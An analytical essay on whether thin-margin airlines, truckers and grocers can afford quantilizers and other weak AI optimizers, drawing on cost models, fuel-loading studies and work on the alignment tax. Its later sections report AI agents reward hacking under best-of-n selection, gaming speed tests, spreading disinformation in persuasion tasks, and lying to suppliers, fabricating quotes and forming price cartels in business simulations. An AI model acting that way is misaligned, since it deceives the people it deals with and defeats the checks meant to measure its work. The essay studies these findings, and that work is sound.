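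The choice of base distribution matters as much as q. Many airlines already use optimization software to make plans that people then check. Suppose the airline trusts the approved plans, which cost 94.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan drawn from the cheapest tenth costs about 93.6, a gap of 0.7 percent, with a harm limit of only 10 times. But that limit is now relative to the harm in plans that came from an optimizer. Those plans at least have a track record, which a new and much more powerful system wouldn't have.

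### Many plans in a row

Firms make plans every day, and this is where quantilizers get expensive. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

If the airline draws each of 30 daily plans at random from the dispatchers' cheapest tenth, the expected harm from each day's plan by itself is at most 10 times what it was under the dispatchers, and the same limit applies to the month's total of such harm. But some harm comes from a combination of plans, such as putting off a minor repair on the same aircraft every day for a month. A dispatcher might put off the repair on any single day but would almost never do so 30 days running. Drawing the plans this way can make a particular combination of 30 plans up to 10³⁰ times as likely as it was under the dispatchers, and a limit that high gives no practical protection.

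The airline can restore the limit by treating the month as a single plan and drawing from the dispatchers' cheapest tenth of months. But if costs vary independently from day to day, good and bad days mostly cancel out, and the dispatchers' monthly averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.37. The cheapest tenth of months averages 99.4 per day, so the airline saves 0.6 points instead of 3.5, and its gap is 6.8 percent.

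I don't think this settles the matter, because most of the harm an airline worries about probably comes from single plans, or from patterns an inspector could look for separately.

### Flat problems and rare solutions

In some planning problems, a moderate mistake costs almost nothing. A grocer that orders too much stock at a time pays for extra storage, and one that orders too little pays for extra deliveries. In the standard order-quantity model, ordering x times the best quantity makes storage and delivery costs ½(x + 1/x) times their minimum. Ordering 10 percent too much therefore raises these costs by 0.5 percent, 20 percent too much by 1.7 percent, and 50 percent too much by 8.3 percent. If storage and delivery make up 5 percent of the grocer's total costs, the 20 percent mistake raises the total by less than 0.1 percent.

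Near the bottom of a smooth cost curve the slope is almost zero, so a firm that misses the minimum slightly loses an amount proportional to the square of its mistake. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built an economic theory on this in 1985. They called behavior that leads to such small losses near-rational, and showed that it can still have large effects on the rest of the economy.

An aircraft's fuel efficiency also changes little near its most efficient speed. Manufacturers publish a "long-range cruise" speed that is usually 3 to 5 percent faster than the most fuel-efficient one but reduces the distance flown per ton of fuel by only 1 percent.

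Routing and crew scheduling are different, because a schedule consists of many separate choices and a good one needs most of them to be right. Suppose a schedule has 200 choices, dispatchers get each one wrong 10 percent of the time, and each wrong choice adds 0.1 percent to the cost. On average, they make 20 wrong choices, so their schedules cost 2 percent more than the best one. About 1 in 120 of their schedules is within 1 percent of the best, but only about 1 in 60 million is within 0.1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would produce schedules that cost, on average, just under 1 percent more than the best.

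Larger schedules make good plans even rarer. With 2,000 choices, where each mistake adds 0.01 percent to the cost, the dispatchers' schedules still average 2 percent above the best, but only about 1 in 4 quadrillion comes within 1 percent of it. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages about 1.65 percent above the best, only about 0.35 points less than the dispatchers. Mistakes average out across so many choices that even the dispatchers' cheapest schedules cost nearly as much as their ordinary ones.

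Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that if all plans cost about the same, a firm should imitate its trusted source, because departing from it adds risk without any gain. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common plans are much better than average. In the order-quantity problem, the grocer therefore loses little by leaving its staff's habits alone. A hard optimizer does have an advantage on the 2,000-choice schedule, of at most the 2 percent by which the dispatchers miss the best plan.

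### How much of the gap is real

The optimality gap compares two calculated costs, and the calculation is biased in favor of the hard optimizer. Suppose an airline has 100 equally good plans, and its software estimates the cost of each with a typical error of 1 percent. The plan with the lowest estimate will look about 2.5 percent cheaper than the average, purely by luck. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. An airline that picked a plan at random would appear to waste 2.5 percent, even though every plan is equally good.

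The dispatchers' plans usually do differ in true cost. If their true costs have a standard deviation of 2 and the estimates have an independent error of 1, the plan that looks best out of 100 has an estimated cost of 94.4 and a true cost of 95.5. The real difference between a hard and a weak optimizer is then about 11 percent smaller than it would be with perfect estimates, or 29 percent smaller if the error is 2. The hard optimizer still gives better results, because ordinary random errors reduce the benefit of searching harder but don't reverse it.

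For a reversal, the errors have to be worse among the plans that look best. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the base source produces it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is a reasonable guide to A and B, which make up 98 percent of what the source produces, but a maximizer always chooses C, the worst of the three. C has an acceptability of 0.4, while the source averages 0.74 without any optimization. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose C 4 percent of the time and A the rest, for an average of 0.88, so weak optimization does better here than either maximizing or not optimizing at all. At q = 0.1 the average falls to 0.80, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always chooses C too.

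In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied how common this shape is, mainly in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the one with the highest score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem allows quality to keep rising. Quality may also rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a rise followed by a fall is common in practice.

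Best-of-n selection is similar to a quantilizer. An answer is at most n times as likely to be selected as it was to appear in a single draw, so the harm limit is n times the base level. In the dispatcher example, the best of 100 plans costs 95.0 on average, slightly more than the 94.7 of a quantilizer with the same limit. Evidence about where best-of-n selection starts to do damage therefore also helps indicate how small q should be.

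Weather delays also add to the cost of a rival's plan. Suppose the rival chooses the cheapest plan, at 93, which leaves crews very little time to change aircraft, and delays add 4. The weak optimizer's plan costs 94.7 but leaves more time, so delays add only 2.5. The plans then cost 97.0 and 97.2 in operation, which shrinks the gap from almost 2 percent to 0.2 percent. A competent rival would include delays in its cost estimate and find a plan that beats both. The weak optimizer keeps this kind of advantage only on costs that the rival has failed to model.

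Rivals are unlikely to find the theoretical best plan either. If the best competing airline achieves 94 in practice, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 trails it by 0.8 percent instead of 1.9 percent, and the one with q = 0.1 trails it by 2.7 percent.

### What experiments have measured

Carey's 2019 paper tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the system received a misleading goal. The hopping robot, for example, earned its score by leaning forward, so a system that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. People supplied the base distribution by playing the games.

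The quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximizers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey points out that a quantilizer trained on a limited number of examples only approximates the one in the theorems. The tasks also used goals chosen to mislead, so the results are weak evidence about an airline whose cost estimates are mostly right.

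More recent evidence comes from simulated robots with a mostly sensible goal. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a control program that proposes 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator scores each sequence for safety and progress, and the robot carries out one of them. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the scoring simulator, then compared always taking the top score with "soft" selection, which picks at random but favors higher scores. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule.

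| Error in the scoring simulator | Top score | Soft selection |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

With no selection, the robot succeeded in 43.8 percent of runs, so moderately soft selection roughly doubled the benefit of selecting when the arm's response was wrong. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit.

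These differences are less certain than they look. Each figure is based on 600 runs, so it has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Khattar and colleagues also tried four degrees of softness for each error and highlighted one, which differed from error to error. Selecting results this way could introduce another optimizer's curse. Oddly, 53.0 percent is higher than the 49.8 percent that the robot achieved by taking the top score from a simulator with no errors. This may be chance, or it may be because the score covers only the next five steps of movement and so is an imperfect guide even when the simulator is perfect.

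The same experiment gives a rough idea of how pessimistic the harm limit is. With noisy object positions, Khattar and colleagues counted the decisions in which the simulator predicted that the selected movement was safe but it was not. The count rose 1.7-fold, from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, while the theoretical limit rises 15-fold over that range. With the other two errors, the count rose about threefold. If planning problems behave similarly, a firm could use a much smaller q than the worst case suggests. However, the limit is meant for the case in which dangerous plans are concentrated among the best-looking ones, and a robot moving apples and frying pans may not be a good test of that case.

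*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares software speedups in an isolated test with speedups in real programs. AI agents rewrote small, heavily used pieces of code to run faster in the test. The researchers then put the code into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the original agent had gamed the test in 55 percent of 38 cases, and a successor produced by many rounds of automated improvement did so in 32 percent. A rival's measured efficiency can therefore overstate its real efficiency by a lot, but a better optimizer doesn't necessarily game its tests more.

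### Computing costs and the trusted source

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 1/q plans from the trusted source and take the best. Jermyn (2022) objects in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this is a poor use of computing power. Drawing 100 answers from a language model takes 100 times as much computation as drawing one, and Jermyn thinks training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of it.

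This objection is weaker for a firm that makes a few expensive plans. If a crew schedule costs $10 to generate, 100 cost $1,000, or 0.01 percent of a $10 million crew bill, but a million would cost as much as the crews. Only 1 in 60 million schedules comes within 0.1 percent of the best, so finding one this way would be too expensive, whatever the airline thinks about the harm limit.

Human dispatchers can't produce 100 complete schedules every day, so in practice the trusted source would be an AI model that imitates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies a related safeguard, which penalizes an AI agent for straying from a trusted policy. The paper shows that the penalty stops being reliable for advanced agents when the trusted policy is itself a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. A quantilizer limits harm in a different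 way, but it depends on its source just as much. If the imitation produces a dangerous plan 50 times as often as real dispatchers would, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may produce it 500 times as often as they would.

### No commercial trial

There appears to be no published trial of a quantilizer in a business. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build. The same seems true of aspiration-based agents, which aim for a target instead of a maximum. An airline might ask such an agent for an average cost of 95 and an average delay of ten minutes, and the agent would have no reason to improve on either. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* presents this work as a complement to quantilizers and argues that too few researchers pursue designs that don't maximize anything.

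In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind acknowledges that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier AI systems. It names one exception, which trains an agent only on short-term results and has an overseer approve its reasoning. That method limits how far ahead the agent learns to plan, so an airline can't use its results to estimate how much more it would pay if it drew its flight plans from the cheapest tenth rather than always choosing the cheapest.

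## What thin-margin industries do with costly precautions

No business has published a trial of a quantilizer, but airlines and trucking companies have long paid for other precautions, and researchers have measured what some of them cost. If firms with thin margins couldn't afford a one percent cost, these industries should already have dropped precautions that expensive. Their record also helps test the argument's fifth premise, that weak optimization brings a firm nothing to offset its cost.

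### Fuel that airlines carry and don't burn

American rules require a domestic flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination and then fly for another 45 minutes. If the forecast for the destination is bad enough, the aircraft also needs fuel to reach an alternate airport. Dispatchers usually load more than this, because headwinds or traffic can make a flight burn more than planned. Their software suggests how much to add. One of its figures, SCF99 (statistical contingency fuel), is the amount that would have let 99 percent of similar flights in the past year land without using their reserve.

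Megan Ryerson, Mark Hansen and two colleagues studied about 570,000 flights that a large American airline operated in 2012 and 2013. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* reports their results. Most aircraft burn an extra pound of fuel to carry 10 pounds for 2,000 miles. On a typical flight, carrying fuel that was still in the tanks at landing used 4.48 percent of the fuel burned. The rules required much of that unused fuel. The voluntary excess was fuel for alternate airports that the rules did not require, plus contingency fuel above SCF99, an estimate of the amount that would be enough for 99 percent of similar flights. Carrying this excess used 1.04 percent of the fuel burned and cost the airline $51.7 million a year.

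So this airline was voluntarily spending almost exactly GE's one percent of fuel on a precaution. If every airline did the same in 2026, the cost would equal 7.6 percent of the industry's operating profit in IATA's June forecast.

The excess fuel recovers some of its cost by preventing diversions. A diversion costs about $25,000 in direct operating costs, and the excess fuel cost about $72 a flight, so it paid for itself if it prevented one diversion in every 350 flights. With only SCF99 on board, about 1 flight in 100 would have used its reserve, and the airline would have broken even only if nearly 3 in 10 of those flights had diverted. The actual share would probably have been lower, because a flight that uses some of its reserve can often still land where it planned to. The excess fuel therefore probably had a net cost, but less than the full 1 percent.

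### Why dispatchers load it

Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, modeled the dispatcher's decision. Each extra minute's worth of fuel costs an amount c to carry. If the flight runs short and has to use its reserve, each missing minute costs p, which includes whatever value the dispatcher puts on safety. A dispatcher who minimizes the expected total adds fuel until:

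**chance of running short = c / (p + c)**

Kang inferred from the amounts 96 dispatchers loaded that p averaged about 1,200 times c. A dispatcher with that ratio accepts about a 1 in 1,200 chance of using the reserve.

A ratio of 1,200 is less extreme than it sounds because c is tiny. On a 1,000-mile flight in a small Airbus, carrying one more minute's fuel (about 94 pounds) burns roughly 6 pounds, which costs just under $3 at the fuel price Kang assumes. Multiplying by 1,200 gives about $3,300 for each minute of reserve used, so using seven or eight minutes would cost as much as a diversion. By this rough calculation, the dispatchers' caution is close to what costs alone would justify.

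Dispatchers also had good reason to distrust the software's suggestions. When Kang tested the airline's SCF99 figures, they did slightly worse than giving every flight the same number. The software compared each flight with past flights on the same route at the same hour, and did not use that day's weather forecast.

Kang then combined several machine-learning models, which roughly halved the mean squared error of the airline's fuel forecasts. With the fuel loads dispatchers had chosen, 0.03 percent of test flights on the largest group of routes used reserve fuel. Loading the upper end of the new model's 95 percent prediction interval would have raised that share to 1.7 percent. Kang enlarged the margins until the share fell to 0.02 percent, which gave up only about 6 percent of the savings and left $61.5 million a year.

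Restoring the safety margin was much more expensive when the fuel forecasts were worse. In a second method, Kang kept the airline's forecasts and improved only the contingency figures. Returning to the dispatchers' level of safety then used up about three quarters of the savings at the 95 percent setting.

An airline can therefore improve its fuel forecast as much as it likes and still keep a generous safety margin. Better optimization in one part of planning makes the precaution in another part cheaper.

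However, the claim of equal safety depends on very few flights. In the largest group, 0.03 percent of the 52,911 test flights is about 16 flights. Bad days also affect many aircraft at once, so an airport that could normally take a diverted flight may be full. UK Aviation News' *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (2026) describes a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick that ran into windshear three times during Storm Amy in October 2025. The crew's first request to divert was refused. They had taken extra fuel because of the storm, according to Sky TG24's *Aereo Ryanair atterra a Manchester con 9 minuti di carburante residuo* (2026), but three failed landings used it up. The aircraft landed with about nine minutes of fuel left.

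The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation branch, reports a similar case from December 2023. The crew of a Boeing 787 wanted to divert to East Midlands Airport in high winds, but the airport had no capacity for the aircraft. It landed at Birmingham with less than its final reserve of fuel. A dispatcher who loads more fuel than last year's statistics suggest may be thinking of such cases.

### Managers who want less fuel on board

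Other airlines carried a lot of unused fuel too. Kang used departure weights, fuel burn, and passenger and cargo loads to estimate how much six American airlines carried. Fuel left over beyond the 45-minute reserve cost the six $1.16 billion to carry in 2012. One airline accounted for $605 million of that, but its cost fell to $372 million in 2013, while the total for the other five changed by less than 1 percent. These estimates are rough, because the assumed empty weights of the aircraft could be several thousand pounds too low, but they suggest that an airline carrying an unusually large amount of extra fuel can cut it quickly.

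Captains at Virgin Atlantic had the final say on how much fuel to load. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2019) followed all 335 eligible captains over more than 40,000 flights. Shortly before takeoff, a captain learns the aircraft's final weight and recalculates how much fuel it needs. Before the experiment, captains kept the final load to no more than 200 kilograms above the calculated amount on only 42 percent of flights.

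In early 2014 the airline told all the captains it would monitor their fuel loading and two other fuel-saving habits. Monitoring alone raised correct fuel loading by about a tenth, to roughly 46 percent of flights, and the improvement was still there six months after the experiment. Some captains also received personal targets, which helped further, but the added effect on fuel loading disappeared once the targets stopped.

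Virgin Atlantic's managers knew what the extra fuel cost and wanted captains to use less of it, but they could only nudge them because the captains were strongly unionized, which ruled out financial incentives. The airline capped the targets at 90 percent of a captain's flights to leave room for judgement. It reported no fuel-related safety incidents during or after the study, but Gosnell and colleagues lacked the detailed safety data needed to look for smaller changes in risk.

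### Profit and accidents

Airlines keep their fuel margins despite constant pressure to save money, but they might cut other precautions where accountants can't see the difference. Accident records offer an indirect test. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly at the smaller carriers.

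Badly run airlines may be both unprofitable and unsafe, so the correlation doesn't prove that losses cause accidents. But a financially weak airline has a plausible reason to spend less on safety. Suppose a crash would cost $2 billion, and a precaution that costs $1 million a year lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 in 1,000. The precaution prevents an average loss of $2 million a year, so a rich airline should buy it. The owners of an airline worth $500 million can't lose more than that, so for them the precaution prevents an average loss of only $500,000 a year. Creditors, insurers and victims would bear the rest. Insurers can counter this by charging careless airlines more, but only if they notice the carelessness.

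A later study by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal.

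The two findings can both be true, because Rose compared airlines by how profitable they were and Madsen compared each airline with its own goal. An airline that always earns little can be exactly on target. Madsen's result suggests that the risk is greatest when an airline is close to its goal and a small saving decides whether managers reach it. An airline with $10 billion of revenue that is $30 million short of its goal could close the gap by using 1 percent less fuel. If a weak optimizer were costing it that much, somebody would propose raising the optimizer's setting that year.

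Neither study measured precautions directly, and accidents are rare enough that an airline could cut back for years without having one. The evidence is consistent with some airlines becoming somewhat less safe. It doesn't show that thin margins make all airlines give up costly precautions, since many of the large, low-profit carriers in the period Rose studied had a smaller increase in accidents than the small ones.

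### Electronic logs for truck drivers

Truckers in the United States may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades many of them recorded their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule published in the Federal Register that December, required most drivers to use electronic logs instead, starting in December 2017. A federal study had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, FreightWaves reports.

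Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this with data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers could use them as a comparison group, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. The rule changed little for those carriers, but anything else that affected trucking in those months should have affected them too.

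Drivers did obey the hours limits more. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the worst violations fell by about 36 percent soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50 percent once the government enforced it strictly.

Crashes rose by 9 percent at carriers with 2 to 20 trucks and by 11.6 percent in another group, apparently drivers who own a single truck, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Unsafe driving violations increased at carriers of every size, but more at small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott attributes this to drivers trying to work faster because they had lost productive time. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, averaging 60 miles an hour, would have to average more than 65 to do it in 11.

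The finding on compliance is firmer than the one on crashes. The data end less than nine months after the rule took effect, and the University of Arkansas summary says only that the rule may have contributed to an increase in crashes. Small carriers also haul different freight from large ones, so the comparison is imperfect. Fatal crashes involving large trucks rose by 5.4 percent per mile traveled between 2016 and 2020, but that period includes the first year of the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal.

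The rule applied to almost everyone, but its cost was not shared evenly. Large carriers had already adjusted, so the lost hours fell mainly on small carriers that had been stretching the limits. Those carriers could not expect shippers to pay them more for becoming as slow as their rivals already were, so their drivers had to make up the time in other ways.

### Which precautions last

| Precaution | Who suffers if it is missing | Can an inspector check it? | Do rivals pay for it too? | Who controls it | What happened |
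|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45-minute fuel reserve | Airline and passengers | Yes | Yes, by law | Regulator | Virtually all flights land with it |
| Voluntary extra fuel | Airline and passengers | Yes, but no rule requires it | Often, by custom | Dispatchers and captains | Survives, but monitoring can trim it |
| Limit on truckers' hours | Driver, carrier and other road users | Yes, with electronic logs | Yes, by law | Driver | Compliance rose |
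| Safe driving speed | Driver, carrier and other road users | Only now and then | Unevenly | Driver | Eroded at small carriers |

Letting employees decide kept extra fuel on planes but didn't keep trucks at safe speeds. A dispatcher doesn't pay for the extra fuel and will be held responsible if a flight runs short. Many truckers are paid by the mile, so they lose money by slowing down. Leaving a precaution to employees therefore seems to work only when it costs them little.

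A weak optimizer that one airline adopts alone looks most like the voluntary extra fuel. Both add a little to the cost of every ordinary flight to avoid something rare. The fuel shows that an airline will accept a cost of about 1 percent of its fuel for this, at least when it recovers part of the money. That is much less than the 3.8 percent gap of the invented quantilizer with q = 0.1, and a little over half the 1.9 percent gap at q = 0.01.

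The extra fuel is also harder to eliminate than a weak optimizer would be, because hundreds of dispatchers and captains decide how much to load. Virgin Atlantic needed their unions' approval even to run an experiment. A quantilizer's q is a single setting, so a manager under pressure to meet a profit goal could change it for every flight at once.

Flights occasionally use most of their safety margin, which also reminds dispatchers why it is there. A quantilizer guards against harm that its cost estimates miss, so if it avoided a dangerous plan, the airline would see from its records only that it had chosen a more expensive one. The owners would have even less reason to keep paying for it if the harm would fall mostly on people outside the airline.

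Requiring every airline to use a quantilizer would solve some of these problems, but the truckers' response to electronic logs suggests how airlines might get around the rule. An inspector could easily confirm that q was 0.1. The airline could still pick a base distribution full of aggressive plans, with short rest periods and tight connections, and draw from the cheapest tenth of those. The rule would also have to cover the base distribution, which is much harder to inspect than q.

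## Whether competition pushes firms toward AI that optimizes harder

The argument's fifth premise is that an airline's weak optimizer doesn't pay for itself. If it did, the airline would have no reason to drop it or to get around a rule requiring one. AI researchers discuss the same question in terms of the safety tax (or alignment tax), which is the performance or money a user gives up by choosing a safer AI system over the most capable one. Some expect competition to eliminate any system with such a tax. Others think buyers will often accept the tax, or that many safety measures don't impose one.

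### The pessimistic case

In one pessimistic argument, competition works like evolution and can spread dishonest AI even if no firm wants it. AI systems differ, and firms copy the ones that earn the most. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The difference may rarely matter, but when it does, the less restricted system earns more, and other firms adopt it. As months go by without trouble, firms also remove human checks to save money.

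This kind of selection can work much faster than selection among firms, which would take 72 years to leave an airline with 1 percent higher costs at half the size of its rival. Suppose one airline in five reviews its planning software each year and switches to whichever system makes the cheapest plans. A weak optimizer would then lose half its users in about three years, without any airline going bankrupt. Airlines could also easily measure the difference by running two planners on the same flights, whereas a 1 percent fuel saving is hard to detect among the other changes in their yearly accounts.

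In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the general worry that people who give up some goodness to gain power may improve their chances against those who don't, so "if the future involves a lot of competition, then goodness loses". His main example is a value system he calls locust-like, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse and might fall behind.

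Carlsmith separates competition involving locusts, which have no wish to stop, from races that all the participants would rather avoid, such as arms races. He is optimistic that better technology will help people coordinate to stop many such races. Competition between airlines is much closer to an arms race, because no airline values hard optimization for its own sake. If all airlines had to give it up, they would pass most of the cost on to passengers.

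He also distinguishes two kinds of alignment tax. The first is the burden of getting an AI to pursue a good goal at all. The second is the disadvantage that comes from the goal itself, since an AI that refuses to lie may lose a negotiation even if it works exactly as its designers intended. Weak optimization is a tax of the first kind, because a firm that could write down everything it cared about wouldn't need it.

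In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) claim more cautiously that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages" relative to firms that prioritize speed. For example, a developer that delays a model for more testing could lose customers to a less careful one. Bengio and colleagues add that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company may spend too little on preventing them even without rivals.

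### Which kind of contest thin margins create

The developer in that example loses because it is late, whereas a trucking company with a weak optimizer loses because its plans cost more. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes these problems. An AI system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. How much each matters depends on the contest. In a race to build an AI that rapidly improves itself, a system that is twice as capable and half the price could still lose by arriving 100 days late.

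A quantilizer might run on the same computers as a hard optimizer and be ready on the same day, so its only disadvantage is that its plans are worse. An airline that follows a worse plan spends more on fuel or crew, which hurts it when margins are thin and firms compete on cost. In pricing, a weak optimizer could also lose revenue, as Spirit did when the large US airlines got better at selling a few cheap seats on each flight.

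Timing matters much less to a trucking company than to an AI developer. A trucking company that adopts a better planner a year after its rivals has a bad year, but a developer that releases a model a year late may have nothing to sell. Evidence that developers cut safety testing to release sooner is therefore a poor guide to whether trucking companies could stay in business with weaker optimization.

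Kokotajlo thinks it's plausible that sacrificing things people value brings only small gains. If so, the sacrifice decides the outcome only when competition on cost and performance is very intense. He adds that such competition is most likely where timing doesn't matter, because small differences then have time to outweigh luck. Trucking fits this description well, since carriers have had decades to compete on cost and a 1 percent difference can equal a truckload carrier's whole profit.

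Among his examples, impact regularization is the closest to weak optimization. It modifies an AI to avoid having large effects on the world. He guessed that it would do badly in a struggle between governments, whose AI advisers need to have large effects, but could remain competitive in an economy that AI takes over gradually. He calls his comments on such proposals "mere hot takes", but the guess about the economy fits the case of a flight planner, which can save fuel without large effects on the world.

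### Experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems behave worse when they compete. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. The models got better at this but also misbehaved more, even when explicitly instructed to remain truthful.

| Task | Gain | Increase in misconduct |
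|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These are relative increases, so the effect on customers depends on how common deception was to begin with. A 14 percent increase would raise a 10 percent deception rate to 11.4 percent.

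The 6.3 percent gain in sales would tempt a grocer more than it would tempt most firms. Suppose a grocer spends $70 of every $100 in sales on goods, and its other costs stay the same when it sells more. Selling 6.3 percent more would add $1.89 to a profit of $2.10, an increase of 90 percent. Real shoppers come back every week and would notice some of the deception, so the lasting gain would probably be smaller.

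El and Zou's result is the most direct evidence that optimizing harder for a commercial goal can cause damage that the goal doesn't measure. But it concerns persuasion, where deceiving the audience is one of the easiest ways to win. A flight-planning system can't make an aircraft burn less fuel by deceiving it. It could exploit an error in a weather model or a gap in the crew rest rules, but this experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

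Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests how well AI models run a whole business. In its Vending-Bench 2, each model receives $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Futurism reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the solo version, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In a competitive version, which puts several machines at the same location and lets the models email and trade with one another, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel.

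Later models give mixed evidence on whether good behavior costs money:

- Claude Opus 4.7 fabricated quotes in negotiations with suppliers and refunded none of the customers who received faulty items. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded all of them, quoted real prices and still earned more in the competitive version, although it did take part in price cartels.
- Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such deception, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but it earned less than earlier models. Part of the reason seems to be that other agents could exploit it more easily, so the drop in earnings isn't simply the price of honesty.
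- Claude Fable 5 went back to deceiving. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes it lying to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planning to make a rival dependent on it for supplies.

NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two models equally prone to collusion would differ by at least that much about 10 percent of the time.

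In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won a round of the competitive version with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5 made about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about $3,200, TechFeed reports. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. As in Bertrand's model, a price half a percent lower costs the seller one cent a bottle and wins every customer if customers always buy the cheapest drink.

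The same round suggests how much competition reduces profit. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs when it ran a machine alone, about $4,200 more than it made against two rivals. The gap between the honest GPT-5.5 and the dishonest Opus 4.7 also shows that ability can matter more than scruples. But different models vary in many ways at once, so measuring the tax properly would require running one model with and without permission to deceive, or at several settings of a weak optimizer.

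*CoffeeBench* (2026) has AI agents run two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own net income. When the researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and varied the model running one of them, misconduct depended on the model receiving a proposal as well as the one making it. A firm with a well-behaved AI may therefore protect customers from its rivals' AI too, at least from schemes that need its cooperation, such as a cartel.

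*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a July 2026 paper on penalties for dishonest agents in online marketplaces, notes that earlier work repeatedly found agents behaving worse when honesty did not give them the highest payoff. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested one way to make honesty more profitable. AI sellers in a simulated online market could deceive buyers about their goods, and faced higher platform fees, debt or a price war. Where sellers had both reputations and warranties, deception stayed near zero under higher fees and debt, but in a price war it rose to about the level seen in markets with only reputations.

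The researchers created these pressures with prompts, so the agents were told about a price war but faced no real threat of closure. Even so, the result fits the difference between shared and private costs. Higher platform fees affect every seller, so they give no seller a reason to fear a cheaper rival, but a price war does. An airline would therefore be more likely to drop a precaution when a competitor is cutting fares than when fuel is expensive.

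### Constraints that customers pay for

A common reply to the pessimists is that constraints often make a product worth buying. After its first training, a language model can continue any kind of text, including nonsense and abuse, and few businesses have a use for it. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Customers pay for this version, even though it writes a much narrower range of text.

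Some AI abilities have no commercial value. An AI that could plan a billion years ahead would be no more useful to a grocer than one that could plan next month's deliveries, so limiting how far ahead it plans would cost the grocer almost nothing. Abilities can be limited separately, and a safety measure may restrict only those that nobody pays for.

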